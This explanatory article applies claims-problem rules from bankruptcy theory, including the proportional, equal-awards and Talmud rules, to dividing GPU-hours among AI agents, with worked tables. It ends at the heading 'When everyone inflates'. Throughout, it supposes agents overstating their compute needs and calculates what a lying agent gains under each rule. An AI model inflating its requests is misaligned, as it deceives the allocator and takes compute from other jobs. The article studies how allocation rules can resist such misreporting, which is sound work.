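# Dividing scarce compute among AI agents that can overstate their needs

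## What it means to divide compute that is in short supply

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, starting experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Every step uses compute, the working time of specialised chips, which operators often measure in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). If agents sharing a fixed supply of compute together request more than is available, someone has to choose a rule for dividing it based on their requests. Whoever chooses the rule usually cannot observe how much compute each agent could use, so an agent may get a larger share by overstating its needs.

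Economists study the same arithmetic in the bankruptcy problem, or claims problem, in which a court must divide a failed firm's assets among creditors who are owed more than the assets are worth. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the field, whose formal study began in earnest with a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. Thomson traces the proportional rule, which gives every claimant the same fraction of its claim, to Aristotle. The equal-awards rule, which gives every claimant the same amount, capped at its claim, goes back to Maimonides in the 12th century. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler gave the Talmud rule, a hybrid of equal awards and equal losses, its modern form in 1985.

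### Agents on one budget

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, that ran experiments on a cluster's idle nodes for two weeks. Each tried to train a small language model to a target quality in fewer steps than anyone had managed. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Getting them to use the idle nodes well was surprisingly hard. Claude Code left too many unused, and Codex ran sweeps through settings that yielded little.

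Letting agents take whatever compute is free works until none is free. After that, the fastest agent gets whatever frees up next. *Budget*, a documentation page from the software company Docker, describes a spending limit for teams of agents that also has no rule for dividing the money. Agents that name the same budget draw on one shared amount, and the run stops when it is used up. In the page's example, two agents share three cents, and if one spends it all first, the other gets nothing.

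The alternative is to ask agents beforehand how much compute they need. Meta (2026) does this with an agent that runs experiments on the models that rank its advertisements. Before the agent starts on a plan, it estimates the total GPU compute it will need and an engineer approves a budget. Runs pause or halt when they reach the budget threshold. In this case the engineer has only one agent to budget for. If there were three such agents and too little compute for all of them, the engineer would need a rule for dividing it.

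### Supply, need, claim and award

Suppose an allocator (a person, or an orchestrating program that assigns work and resources to other agents) has a *supply* of 120 GPU-hours. Agents A, B and C can use 30, 60 and 110 hours, which are their *needs*. Each agent knows its own need, but the allocator knows none of them. Each agent reports a number, its *claim*, which may differ from its need. The rule then gives each agent a number of hours, its *award*. If all three agents are honest, their claims add up to 200 hours, 80 more than the supply.

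Agent *i* claims *c<sub>i</sub>* and receives *x<sub>i</sub>* from a supply *E*. A *claims problem* is a list of claims and a supply too small to cover their sum. Thomson's definition also allows the sum of the claims to equal the supply. The definition does not include needs. The classical theory takes claims as given, as a court does after verifying them, but this is a problem with agents because *c<sub>i</sub>* can exceed what agent *i* needs.

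The allocator accepts no claim above 120 hours, the total supply, since no agent can use more compute than exists. Under the equal-awards and Talmud rules, this *claim ceiling* does not change the awards, a property that Thomson lists as claims truncation invariance. The proportional rule lacks this property, so without the ceiling B could claim 12,000 hours and receive all but about an hour and a half of the 120.

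An allocator could give each agent 40 hours without asking what any of them needs. But A would then hold 10 hours it cannot use, while B went 20 short and C 70. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) tests more informed ways of dividing a money budget among the phases of a single pipeline of agents. In its method, a language model estimates how much each phase would gain from further spending, and a short calculation turns the estimates into a split. On 150 programming tasks, with half the money the pipeline spends when nothing limits it, this method kept 94.4 percent of the unlimited quality, compared with 88.1 percent when a language model chose the split directly. Both methods use knowledge of the phases, so the gap between them does not show how much quality is lost by ignoring needs altogether. For programming, the calculation put most of the money into the phase that revises the code.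 For a question-answering pipeline, it produced a nearly equal split, and an equal split was close to the best available. Equal shares therefore work well in some cases and poorly in others, and an allocator has to know something about needs to tell which. But an agent with its own task to finish has a stake in the estimate of its needs, which a phase in a pipeline does not.

### What most rules have in common

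Thomson's definition of a rule includes two conditions. The awards must add up to the supply, so the rule hands out all 120 hours whenever claims total more than 120. Each award must also be between zero and the agent's claim, so an agent that claims 30 hours never gets more than 30.

Together, these conditions guarantee C at least 30 hours under any rule that meets them. Even if A and B received everything they honestly claim, 90 hours in all, 30 would remain, and only C could take them. But this guarantee depends on the other agents' claims. If B claims 90 hours instead of 60, the conditions alone no longer guarantee C any hours.

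Most rules also treat equals equally, meaning that two agents with the same claim get the same award. A rule that serves agents in a fixed order, such as A before B before C, does not, because agents with the same claim can get different awards.

The remaining condition, *claims monotonicity*, requires that an agent's award not fall if it raises its claim and nothing else changes. Thomson notes that monotonicity conditions are easy to satisfy in claims problems, unlike in many other models of allocation. They also seem hard to object to, since an agent that needs more should not get less for saying so.

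Rules that meet all four conditions can still produce very different allocations. With honest claims, the proportional rule gives A, B and C 18, 36 and 66 hours, and the equal-awards rule gives them 30, 45 and 45. A third rule, which serves the largest claim first and splits ties evenly, also meets the conditions and gives them 0, 10 and 110.

### The temptation to inflate

Claims monotonicity is meant to protect agents with larger needs, but the allocator sees only claims, so it protects agents with larger claims, true or false. An agent therefore never loses compute by overstating its need, and under many rules it gains. When B claims 120 hours instead of 60 under the proportional rule, its award rises from 36 hours to about 55. The supply is unchanged, so the extra 19 hours come out of the awards of A and C.

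The temptation to overstate depends on the rule. Monotonicity requires only that an agent receive no less when it claims more, so the *marginal gain*, the extra award per extra hour claimed, may be zero over a wide range of claims. A rule with this feature can remove the reason to lie without punishing large claims.

Dropping monotonicity does not make agents honest either. A scheduler that serves the smallest claim first, for example, gives them a reason to understate their needs instead of overstating them. If everyone is honest, A gets 30 hours, B gets 60, and C, which has the largest job, gets the remaining 30. If C instead claims 59, it is served before B and receives all 59.

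An agent's best claim often depends on what the other agents claim, and game theory has two standard concepts for this situation. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of claims, one per agent, such that no agent could do better by changing its own claim while the others keep theirs. The claims in an equilibrium may all be false. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than by claiming its true need, whatever the others claim, so an agent can tell the truth without considering the other claims.

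Suppose all three agents want as much compute as they can get. By monotonicity, claiming 120 hours gets each agent at least as much compute as any other claim would, so three claims of 120 form a Nash equilibrium under every rule that meets the conditions above, though not always the only one. Since equal claims receive equal awards, each agent gets 40 hours. The allocator learns nothing from the claims and could have made the same division without asking for them.

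### Jobs that end and searches that do not

That example assumed agents that can always use more compute, but many agents are *satiable*, meaning they gain nothing from compute beyond their need. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a typical case in which an agent runs a program that checks code for type errors, fixes the errors found, and repeats until the check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. Once the check passes, the agent gains nothing from another ten GPU-hours.

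An *insatiable* agent gains from every additional unit of compute. An agent searching for a faster training recipe is nearly insatiable. Both of Prime Intellect's agents set new records in every session, and their instructions were to keep improving on each one. Codex could spend hours on one set of parameters without making progress, so not every unit helped, but nobody can name an amount of compute at which such a search is finished.

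An organisation's demand for compute can look unlimited even when each of its jobs ends. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra class of models for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the GPU allocation to Astra in the training workloads it examined fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week. Researchers had other uses waiting, and allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop.

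Whether an agent is satiable affects what it can gain by lying. Under the equal-awards rule, an honest A receives its full 30 hours. If A is satiable, it gains nothing by claiming more, but if it is insatiable, it can claim 40 hours and get 40. A satiable agent can still gain by lying when its award is less than it needs. Under the proportional rule, B's false claim raised its award to 55 hours, and because B needs 60, it could use all the extra hours.

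### Where the comparison with bankruptcy is weak

A court can check the amount of a creditor's claim against a contract or an unpaid invoice. An agent often has only a forecast of the compute it needs, and sometimes not even a forecast. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a guide to running many agents at once, recommends handling jobs "with an unknown amount of work" by starting agents in a loop until no new findings or errors turn up. Nobody can state how much compute such a job needs before the loop ends.

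An agent can also honestly misjudge how much compute it needs. Nearly 45 hours into its first session for Prime Intellect, Claude Code logged "every marginal lever exhausted". If an allocator had asked then how much more compute it could use, it might have sincerely answered none. Its best valid result before the two agents exchanged notes was 3,100 training steps. Later sessions, which drew on new ideas from human contributors, reduced that to 2,930.

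There may be no exact amount of compute that an agent needs. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen model the quality of a phase as *a*(1 − *e*<sup>−*bx*</sup>), where *x* is the spending, *a* is the highest quality the phase can reach and *b* is how quickly quality approaches that limit. The curve flattens but never stops rising. If B's quality follows this curve and 60 hours bring 90 percent of the attainable quality, 120 hours bring 99 percent. A claim of 120 hours is then exaggerated if "need" means 90 percent but truthful if it means 99, so an allocator who wants honest claims first has to specify the quality level.

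Measuring compute use afterwards is of limited help, because a log of every GPU-hour an agent consumed would record Codex's fruitless sweeps in the same way as the runs that set records.

Compute also differs from money in that an excess share can go to waste. A false claim in bankruptcy moves wealth from one party to another, because a creditor can spend an extra euro as well as anyone else can. But if agent A receives 40 hours of compute and can use only 30, the other 10 are wasted unless the allocator recovers them in time.

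Finally, a court can usually count the creditors, but software agents are easy to copy. Anthropic describes workflows with dozens to hundreds of agents in a single run. Docker says it uses shared pots because, if each agent had a separate allowance, a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents.

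## How each rule computes the shares

According to Thomson, O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), the discussion paper behind the 1982 article, described disputes dating back to antiquity and derived several rules for settling them.

One of O'Neill's rules gives each creditor the average of what it would collect in a race to the bank, taken over all possible orders of arrival. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, a textbook chapter, describes a race in which each creditor takes its full claim on arrival, or whatever is left. With 120 GPU-hours to divide and honest claims of 30, 60 and 110, the averages for A, B and C are 16.67, 31.67 and 71.67 hours. A cluster that serves agents first come, first served produces the same averages if every order is equally likely, but the shares on a single day can be very different, with A getting nothing if C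 arrives first and B second.

The order of arrival does not affect the shares under the rules that follow. All the shares below are based on honest claims, and *S* is the sum of the claims, 200.

### The proportional rule

Agent *i*'s award under the proportional rule is

*x<sub>i</sub>* = (*E* / *S*) × *c<sub>i</sub>*

The allocator divides the supply by the sum of the claims and multiplies each claim by the result. Here 120 / 200 is 0.6, so every agent gets 60 percent of its claim: 18 hours for A, 36 for B and 66 for C. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes this rule as the most common in practice.

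The usual argument for proportional division is that every dollar of debt should count the same: "one looks at dollars rather than people" (Aumann 2002, *Game Theory in the Talmud*). For compute, this means that an hour A requests counts as much as an hour C requests. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues 2026) connects the rule with Aristotle's principle that unequals should receive unequal treatment in proportion to their relevant differences. Whether the size of a compute need is a relevant difference is debatable, because a large need may come from a large job or from a wasteful way of doing a small one, and the rule gives both the same award.

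Aumann also gives a case in which proportional division looks wrong. If the estate is no larger than the smallest debt, equal division makes sense, because nobody can get more than the whole estate and any debt beyond that is arguably irrelevant. Suppose only 30 GPU-hours were available. Each of the three agents could use all of them, yet the proportional rule would give C 16.5 hours and A 4.5. The claim ceiling would then be 30 hours, which would remove this particular problem by giving each agent 10 hours.

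The proportional rule also leaves every agent short in any shortage, even with the ceiling. If a job is worth nothing until it is finished, the rule can use all 120 hours without completing a single job, although 90 hours would have been enough for A and B together.

### The equal-awards rule

Under the equal-awards rule, one cap applies to everyone:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = min(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *α*), with *α* chosen so that the awards add up to *E*

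The easiest way for the allocator to find the cap *α* is to fill the smallest claims first. An equal split of 120 hours among three agents would be 40 each. A claims less than that, so it gets its full 30. Splitting the remaining 90 hours between B and C gives 45 each. Both claim more than 45, so the calculation stops, with *α* = 45 and awards of 30, 45 and 45. With more agents, the allocator keeps granting in full every claim below the current equal share and splitting the remaining hours equally among the other agents, until no remaining claim is below the share.

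The textbook chapter credits this procedure to Isaac Alfasi, an 11th-century rabbi whom Maimonides followed. Network engineers call the same division max-min fairness, and economists who study satiable agents call it the uniform rule.

The argument for this rule is that it treats creditors equally, rather than each dollar they are owed. Schecter (2012) writes in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* that equal division treats each creditor as equally worthy of payment. The cap only prevents anyone from getting more than they are owed. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe the result as the most equal division possible within that limit.

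A more specific argument is that A should get everything it asked for because it did not cause the shortage. If every agent with a larger claim had claimed only as much as A, the three claims of 30 would have come to 90 hours, which the supply would have covered. B cannot make the same argument, because claims of 30, 60 and 60 come to 150 hours, more than the supply. Thomson calls the requirement that claims like A's be met in full "conditional full compensation".

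Carmen Herrero and Antonio Villar proved in 2002 that only the equal-awards rule satisfies both it and composition down, a condition about a supply that turns out smaller than expected. Suppose the allocator has announced awards of 30, 45 and 45 hours when some machines fail and the supply drops to 100. The allocator could start again from the original claims or treat the announced awards as the new claims. Under equal awards, both calculations give 30, 35 and 35, so the agents have no reason to argue over which one to use. This is a practical advantage on a cluster where machines fail.

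The rule favours small claims. A gets everything it needs, B gets 75 percent and C gets 41 percent. C gets no more hours than B, even though its job is nearly twice as large. Whether that is a defect depends on what C can do with 45 hours. A search for a better training recipe can stop early and keep its best result, but a training run that needs 110 hours may produce little of use in 45.

### The equal-losses rule

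The equal-losses rule starts from the shortfall:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *c<sub>i</sub>* − *β*), with *β* chosen so that the awards add up to *E*

The claims exceed the supply by 80 hours, so each agent loses 26.67 hours. That leaves 3.33 hours for A, 33.33 for B and 83.33 for C. An agent whose claim is smaller than the common loss gets nothing, and the others absorb the rest of the shortfall. A is close to that point, since with a supply of 110 hours instead of 120, the common loss would be 30 hours and A would get nothing.

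Schecter finds the idea of equal losses in a ruling by Maimonides about an auction. If all the bidders back out, the seller loses the highest bid, and each bidder must pay an equal part of it. The bidders caused that loss together, but agents that share a cluster have done nothing comparable, and it is hard to see why a small job should give up as many hours as a large one. Applied to the whole supply, equal losses strongly favours large claims, giving C 76 percent of its claim and A 11 percent. It is mainly useful here as half of the Talmud rule.

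### Three estates and a garment

The Talmud rule takes its name from a ruling in the Mishna, the oldest layer of the Talmud. A man promised his three wives 100, 200 and 300 in their marriage contracts and died leaving less than 600. The Mishna gives the division for three sizes of estate:

| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
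| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The smallest estate is split equally and the largest in proportion to the claims, but the shares of the 200 estate fit neither pattern. Alfasi wrote that his predecessors had discussed the passage at length and could not make sense of it. One modern scholar suspected a copying error.

The key was another passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the Mishna awards them three quarters and one quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that whoever claims half concedes that the other half belongs to the rival, so only one half is in dispute, and they divide it equally. Under this *contested-garment principle*, each of two claimants first receives whatever the other does not claim, and they split the rest equally.

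Aumann and Maschler showed in 1985 that the three puzzling divisions all follow from this principle. In the middle row, the women with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. If they divided 125 by the contested-garment principle, the smaller claimant would concede 25 to the other and they would split the remaining 100 equally. They would get 50 and 75, as in the Mishna. The same holds for every other pair in the table. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any number of creditors, any claims and any estate, exactly one division agrees with the principle for every pair. The Talmud rule picks that division.

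Aumann and Maschler came to this principle after noticing that the Mishna's nine numbers matched the *nucleolus*, a solution from game theory. For every possible coalition, the nucleolus compares what its members receive with what they could secure on their own. It picks the division that makes the smallest of these surpluses as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In a claims problem, a coalition can secure whatever remains after paying everyone else in full, or nothing if nothing remains. David Schmeidler defined the nucleolus only in 1969, so the rabbis cannot have used it, and Aumann and Maschler looked for a simpler principle that gave the same numbers.

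The principle also gives a way to calculate the shares of A, B and C by hand, using a procedure from the 1985 paper. B and C first pool their claims and face A as one party claiming 170 hours. A claims only 30 of the 120 hours, so it concedes 90. B and C concede nothing. The two sides split the disputed 30 hours equally, which leaves A with 15 and the pair with 105. B and C then divide the 105 hours in the same way. B concedes 45 and they split the other 60 equally, so B gets 30 hours and C gets 75. *A coalitional procedure leading to a family of bankruptcy rules* (Moreno-Ternero, 2010) extended this procedure to related rules.

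### The switch at half of total claims

The general formula has two cases:

- if *E* ≤ *S*/2, then *x<sub>i</sub>* = min(*c<sub>i</sub>*/2, *α*)
- if *E* > *S*/2, then *x<sub>i</sub>* = max(*c<sub>i</sub>*/2, *c<sub>i</sub>* − *β*)

Again, the allocator sets *α* or *β* so that the awards add up to the supply. When the supply is at most half of total claims, the allocator applies equal awards to half of each claim. When the supply is larger, every agent gets half its claim, and the allocator divides the remaining supply by applying equal losses to the other halves.

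The half-claims in the example are 15, 30 and 55, which total 100 hours. The supply is 120, so each agent gets its half-claim and 20 hours remain. The other halves also total 100, so the three agents must share a loss of 80 hours. An equal split would be 26.67 hours each, but A is only owed another 15, so it loses all 15 and gets nothing more. Splitting the remaining 65 hours of loss equally between B and C would be 32.5 each, but B is only owed another 30, so it gets nothing more either. C gets all 20 remaining hours and finishes with 75.

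Marek Kaminski, a political scientist, pictured this by representing each agent as an hourglass. Its two chambers are each as large as half the agent's claim, and the thin neck between them holds almost nothing. All the hourglasses have the same height and width, so those with small claims have long necks, and a tube connects them at the bottom. Liquid poured into one settles at the same level in all. Once A's lower chamber is full, the level climbs through A's neck while the extra liquid collects in the other glasses. The picture also shows why only one division can satisfy every pair. Any two glasses filled according to the contested-garment principle stand at the same level, so raising the level in one means raising it in all, and that takes more liquid.

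The next table shows each agent's award as the supply grows, with the claims fixed at 30, 60 and 110. The three agents split the first 45 hours equally.

| Supply | A | B | C | Who gets the next hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 | B and C equally |
| 75 | 15 | 30 | 30 | C alone |
| 100 | 15 | 30 | 55 | C alone |
| 125 | 15 | 30 | 80 | B and C equally |
| 155 | 15 | 45 | 95 | all three equally |
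| 200 | 30 | 60 | 110 | nobody, since all needs are met |

The Talmud rule gives exactly the same awards as the equal-awards rule up to 45 hours, and as the equal-losses rule from 155 hours upwards, so it can be a compromise between the two only between those levels of supply. At 100 hours, which is half of total claims, it coincides with the proportional rule because everyone gets half. This also explains the last row of the Mishna's table, where the estate of 300 is half of the total claims of 600.

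Even when the supply is between 45 and 155 hours, the Talmud rule, a supposed compromise, can give an agent an award outside the range of the other rules' awards. With a supply of 120 hours, B gets 30 hours under the Talmud rule, less than under equal losses (33.33), the proportional rule (36) or equal awards (45).

The Talmud rule favours small claims when the supply is very short and large claims when it is nearly sufficient. In the example, where the supply covers 60 percent of the claims, A and B get half of what they need and C gets 68 percent.

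### The case for the Talmud rule

Aumann and Maschler suggested a link between the switch at one half and the Talmudic maxim that more than half is like the whole and less than half is like nothing. Schecter illustrates the maxim with a lender who holds security for a loan. If the security is worth less than half the loan, the lender cannot have been relying on it, so any repayment from it counts as a gain. If it is worth more than half, the lender expects to be repaid in full and experiences any shortfall as a loss. Moreno-Ternero states the idea as a principle that each agent's rationing should be of the same type as the group's. If the supply is less than half of the total claimed, no agent gets more than half of its own claim. If the supply is more than half, no agent gets less than half of its claim.

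Rashi's argument about concessions gives weaker support than it seems to. Two people cannot both own the same half of a garment, but a dead man's debts to three creditors can all be valid. Schecter makes this point, as does *Allocation under unknown overlaps* (Abraham and Avraham-Re'em, 2026). Needs for compute are like debts in this respect. A's need for 30 hours does not contradict C's need for 110, and needing only 30 does not mean A agrees that the other 90 belong to someone else.

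Abraham and Avraham-Re'em show that the rule also conflicts with reasoning about ownership when there are three claimants. Suppose two people claim a whole garment and a third claims half of it. All three claim every part of that half, so sharing each part equally among its claimants would give the third person one sixth of the garment, but the Talmud rule gives them one quarter. Extending the rule from two claimants to three preserves how each pair divides their combined share, but not the reasoning about who claims which part.

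Its defenders have a better argument in the minimum award it guarantees. With *n* agents, each gets at least

(1/*n*) × min(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *E*)

or one *n*th of its claim, counting no claim as larger than the supply. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, list this property under the name *securement*. In the example it guarantees A 10 hours, B 20 and C 36.67, whatever happens to the other claims, and the Talmud rule's actual awards are well above these amounts. Equal losses breaks the guarantee by giving A only 3.33 hours. The proportional rule breaks it only if somebody claims more than the supply. With the claim ceiling in place, three claims can add up to at most three times the supply, so every agent gets at least a third of its claim.

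The equal-awards rule, however, guarantees more. Each agent gets at least the smaller of its claim and an equal share of the supply, which is 30 hours for A and 40 each for B and C. Equal awards is therefore the better rule if only minimum awards matter. An argument for the Talmud rule must also assume that agents should share the losses as well as the gains.

One way to state that premise is *self-duality*, which requires that dividing the available hours and dividing the missing hours give the same result. If the allocator uses the Talmud rule to divide the missing 80 hours, the cuts are 15, 30 and 35 hours, which leaves the agents with 15, 30 and 75, the same awards as before. The proportional rule is also self-dual, but equal awards is not. Dividing the missing hours equally would cut each agent by 26.67 hours and leave A with 3.33 instead of 30, so A's share would depend on whether the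 problem was described as handing out compute or cutting requests.

Moreno-Ternero and Villar (2003), in *The Talmud Rule and the Securement of Agents' Awards*, used the guarantee to single out the Talmud rule. In Thomson's statement of the result, the contested-garment division is the only two-agent rule that satisfies both securement and self-duality. The result extends to any number of agents if the rule must also be *consistent*, meaning that when some agents leave with their awards, reapplying the rule to the rest doesn't change what they get. Harless, in *Wary of the worst*, considers claimants who arrive late. Maximising the guarantees of those already present leads to equal awards, while protecting both them and the newcomers leads to the Talmud rule.

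Sharing the losses has an obvious drawback for compute. Equal awards would let A finish its job, whereas the Talmud rule gives it 15 of the 30 hours it needs, and a half-finished job may be worthless. The Talmud rule also lacks composition down. If the allocator announces awards of 15, 30 and 75 hours and the supply then falls to 100, recalculating from the original claims gives 15, 30 and 55, while treating the announced awards as claims gives 8.33, 23.33 and 68.33. The agents would disagree about which calculation to use, with C insisting on the second because it would get more hours that way.

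### Moving the switch

Nothing in the arithmetic requires the switch to come at one half. In 2006 Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar replaced the half with a number *θ* (theta) between 0 and 1 and obtained the *TAL-theta family*:

- if *E* ≤ *θS*, then *x<sub>i</sub>* = min(*θc<sub>i</sub>*, *α*)
- if *E* > *θS*, then *x<sub>i</sub>* = max(*θc<sub>i</sub>*, *c<sub>i</sub>* − *β*)

While the supply is below the fraction *θ* of total claims, no agent gets more than that fraction of its own claim. Once the supply is above it, no agent gets less. With *θ* = 1 the supply never exceeds *θS*, and the rule is equal awards. With *θ* = 0 it is equal losses. The honest shares in the example are:

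| *θ* | A | B | C | Same shares as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 33.33 | 83.33 | equal losses |
| 1/3 | 10 | 30 | 80 | |
| 1/2 | 15 | 30 | 75 | Talmud rule |
| 0.6 | 18 | 36 | 66 | proportional rule |
| 3/4 | 22.5 | 45 | 52.5 | |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 45 | equal awards |

A higher *θ* gives A more and C less. As *θ* rises, B's award falls and then rises, so B, the agent in the middle, has no simple preference for a high or low value. The row for one third, or one divided by the number of agents, becomes important when false claims are penalized.

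In the table, the proportional rule gives the same shares as *θ* = 0.6, but only because the supply happens to be 60 percent of total claims. If the supply fell to 100 hours, the matching value would be 0.5. No fixed *θ* matches the proportional rule at every supply, so the rule is not a member of the family.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a family of rules that ranges from the proportional rule to equal awards. Every agent first receives a fixed baseline, or its whole claim if that is smaller, and the allocator divides the rest in proportion to what each agent still lacks. With a baseline of 30 hours, A gets its full claim of 30. The remaining 30 hours go to B and C, which still lack 30 and 80, so the final awards are 30, 38.18 and 51.82 hours. A baseline of zero gives the proportional rule, and a baseline of 45, the cap under equal awards, gives equal awards. English football's Premier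 League shares its broadcasting income in a similar way, with an equal payment to every club and further payments for performance.

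## What an agent gains by overstating its need

Suppose A, B and C can make claims without penalty, and each could always use another hour of compute. An agent's need here therefore means the amount it is entitled to, such as the hours its assigned experiments would take.

### The gain from one more hour

For each of the main rules, Zumer and colleagues derive the marginal gain, which is the extra award an agent receives per extra hour it claims when the other agents' claims stay fixed.

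Under the proportional rule it is

*g<sub>i</sub>* = *E* × (*S* − *c<sub>i</sub>*) / *S*²

or the supply times the other agents' claims, divided by the square of total claims. This is the derivative of the award, *E* × *c<sub>i</sub>* / *S*, where *S* also grows with *c<sub>i</sub>*. It is easier to read as the product of *E* / *S* and (*S* − *c<sub>i</sub>*) / *S*. With honest claims *E* / *S* is 0.6, so another claimed hour brings in 0.6 of an hour at the going rate. But the larger claim also lowers the rate for everyone, including the agent that made it, and the factor (*S* − *c<sub>i</sub>*) / *S* corrects for that. The other agents hold 85 percent of the claims from A's point of view, 70 percent from B's and 45 percent from C's. The marginal gains are therefore 0.51 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.27 for C. They shrink as an agent's own claim grows, but they never reach zero.

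Under the equal-awards rule, an agent whose claim is below the cap gets everything it asks for, so its marginal gain is 1. An agent whose claim is above the cap gets the cap, which its own claim no longer affects, so its marginal gain is 0. With honest claims, A's claim is below the cap of 45, and B's and C's are above it.

Under the Talmud rule the marginal gain depends on how the agent's award comes about:

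- An agent that gets exactly half its claim has a marginal gain of one half.
- If the supply is less than half of total claims, an agent at the cap has a marginal gain of 0, as under equal awards.
- If the supply is more than half of total claims, some number *k* of agents share what remains after everyone has received half. Each of them has a marginal gain of 1 − 1/*k*.

The last formula comes from the way these agents share losses. When one of them claims an extra hour, the shortfall also grows by an hour, and the *k* agents split that loss equally. The agent that raised its claim therefore gains 1 − 1/*k* hours. With honest claims, only C shares in the remainder, so *k* is 1 and C bears all of any shortfall it adds. Its marginal gain is 0, while A and B, which each receive half their claims, have marginal gains of one half. If the supply were 160 hours, all three agents would share the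 losses and each agent's marginal gain would be two thirds.

For the other rules in the TAL-theta family, *θ* replaces one half throughout. Under equal losses, where *θ* is 0, an agent that gets nothing has a marginal gain of 0 and every other agent has a marginal gain of 1 − 1/*k*.

No rule can keep the marginal gain small everywhere. Suppose 120 hours are available and B and C each claim 60. If A claims nothing, B and C receive their full claims. If A also claims 60, a rule that treats equals equally must give each agent 40. A therefore gains 40 hours by claiming 60, an average marginal gain of two thirds, however the rule treats claims between 0 and 60. Zumer and colleagues prove more generally that, with *n* agents, any rule whose awards vary smoothly with claims, apart from a few kinks, has a highest marginal gain of at least (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.9 for ten agents.

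The Talmud rule attains this lower bound. With three agents, its marginal gain never exceeds two thirds. The marginal gain can be 1 under equal awards, and it comes close to 1 under the proportional rule when an agent with a tiny claim faces a supply that nearly covers all claims. The Talmud rule is therefore the safest of the three by this measure. But when an agent inflates its claim by 60 or 90 hours, its total gain is the sum of the marginal gains over all those hours, and the ranking can change when the exaggeration is large.

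### One liar at a time

The table shows how one agent's award changes if it raises its claim to 120 hours while the other two report their true needs. Each cell gives the award before and after.

| Agent that lies | Proportional | Equal awards | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (needs 30) | 18 → 49.7 | 30 → 40 | 15 → 45 |
| B (needs 60) | 36 → 55.4 | 45 → 45 | 30 → 52.5 |
| C (needs 110) | 66 → 68.6 | 45 → 45 | 75 → 75 |

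Under the proportional rule, every agent gains by overstating its need, and the agent with the smallest need gains most. A can quadruple its claim before it reaches the ceiling, whereas C can add only 10 hours. When A lies, the honest agents lose hours in proportion to their claims. B's award drops from 36 hours to 24.8, and C's drops from 66 to 45.5.

Under equal awards, only A can gain hours by lying. An equal split would give each agent 40 hours, and an honest A leaves 10 of its 40 to B and C. Claiming 40 gets A those 10 hours back, and claiming more gets it nothing further. B and C already receive the cap, so larger claims would not increase their awards. An agent can therefore gain hours by lying under this rule only if it would have received everything it needs by being honest, and a satiable agent has no use for the extra hours.

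A's gain of 10 hours is also the smallest possible under any rule that keeps awards in the same order as claims. An honest A gets at most the 30 hours it claims. Once it claims 120, no agent has a larger claim, so no agent gets a larger award. Since the three awards add up to 120 hours, A's must be at least 40.

Under the Talmud rule, A's award grows by half an hour for every extra hour it claims, until it claims 90 hours and receives 45. When A's claim reaches 70, total claims reach 240 and the supply is no longer more than half of them, so the rule switches from equal losses to equal awards on half-claims. A still gets half its claim after the switch, until that half reaches the cap. B's award rises similarly and levels off when B claims 105 hours.

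Under the Talmud rule, the liar's extra hours all come from C. When A lies, C's award falls from 75 hours to 45 while B keeps its 30. When B lies, C loses 22.5 hours and A keeps its 15. So if an allocator hopes that agents will report one another's exaggerations, only C has a motive to do so. Under the other two rules, both honest agents lose when A lies.

B gains more by lying under the Talmud rule (22.5 hours) than under the proportional rule (19.4), even though the Talmud rule has a cap and the proportional rule rewards every claimed hour. This is because each extra hour claimed adds less under the proportional rule as the claim grows. A's marginal gain under that rule falls from 0.51 to 0.24 by the time it claims 120 hours, while under the Talmud rule it stays at one half until the cap. At a claim of 90 hours, A gains 30 hours under the Talmud rule and 23.5 under the proportional rule.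 A gains more under the Talmud rule from any claim between 34 and 113 hours, and more under the proportional rule from larger claims.

The size of the shortage also affects how the two rules compare. The marginal gain under the proportional rule is always less than *E* / *S*, so when supply covers less than half of total claims, every agent gains less than half an hour per extra hour claimed. Under the Talmud rule, every agent below the cap still gains half an hour. But an agent in C's position gains a little under the proportional rule and nothing under the Talmud rule.

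Moving the switch in the Talmud rule greatly changes these gains. The next table shows how many extra hours an agent gets by claiming 120 when it is the only one overstating its need.

| *θ* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal losses) | 60 | 31.67 | 6.67 |
| 1/3 | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| 1/2 (Talmud) | 30 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 17.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 1 (equal awards) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Equal losses is by far the easiest rule to exploit. Under it, A, which has the smallest need, can raise its award from 3.33 hours to 63.33, more than half the supply. The table's trend for A also holds for other numbers. Thomson reports a result by Moreno-Ternero and Villar that a higher *θ* always divides the supply at least as evenly, so the smallest award never falls and the largest never rises. An agent that inflates the smallest claim into the largest trades the smallest award for the largest, so it gains less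 when the rule divides the supply more evenly.

### When everyone inflates

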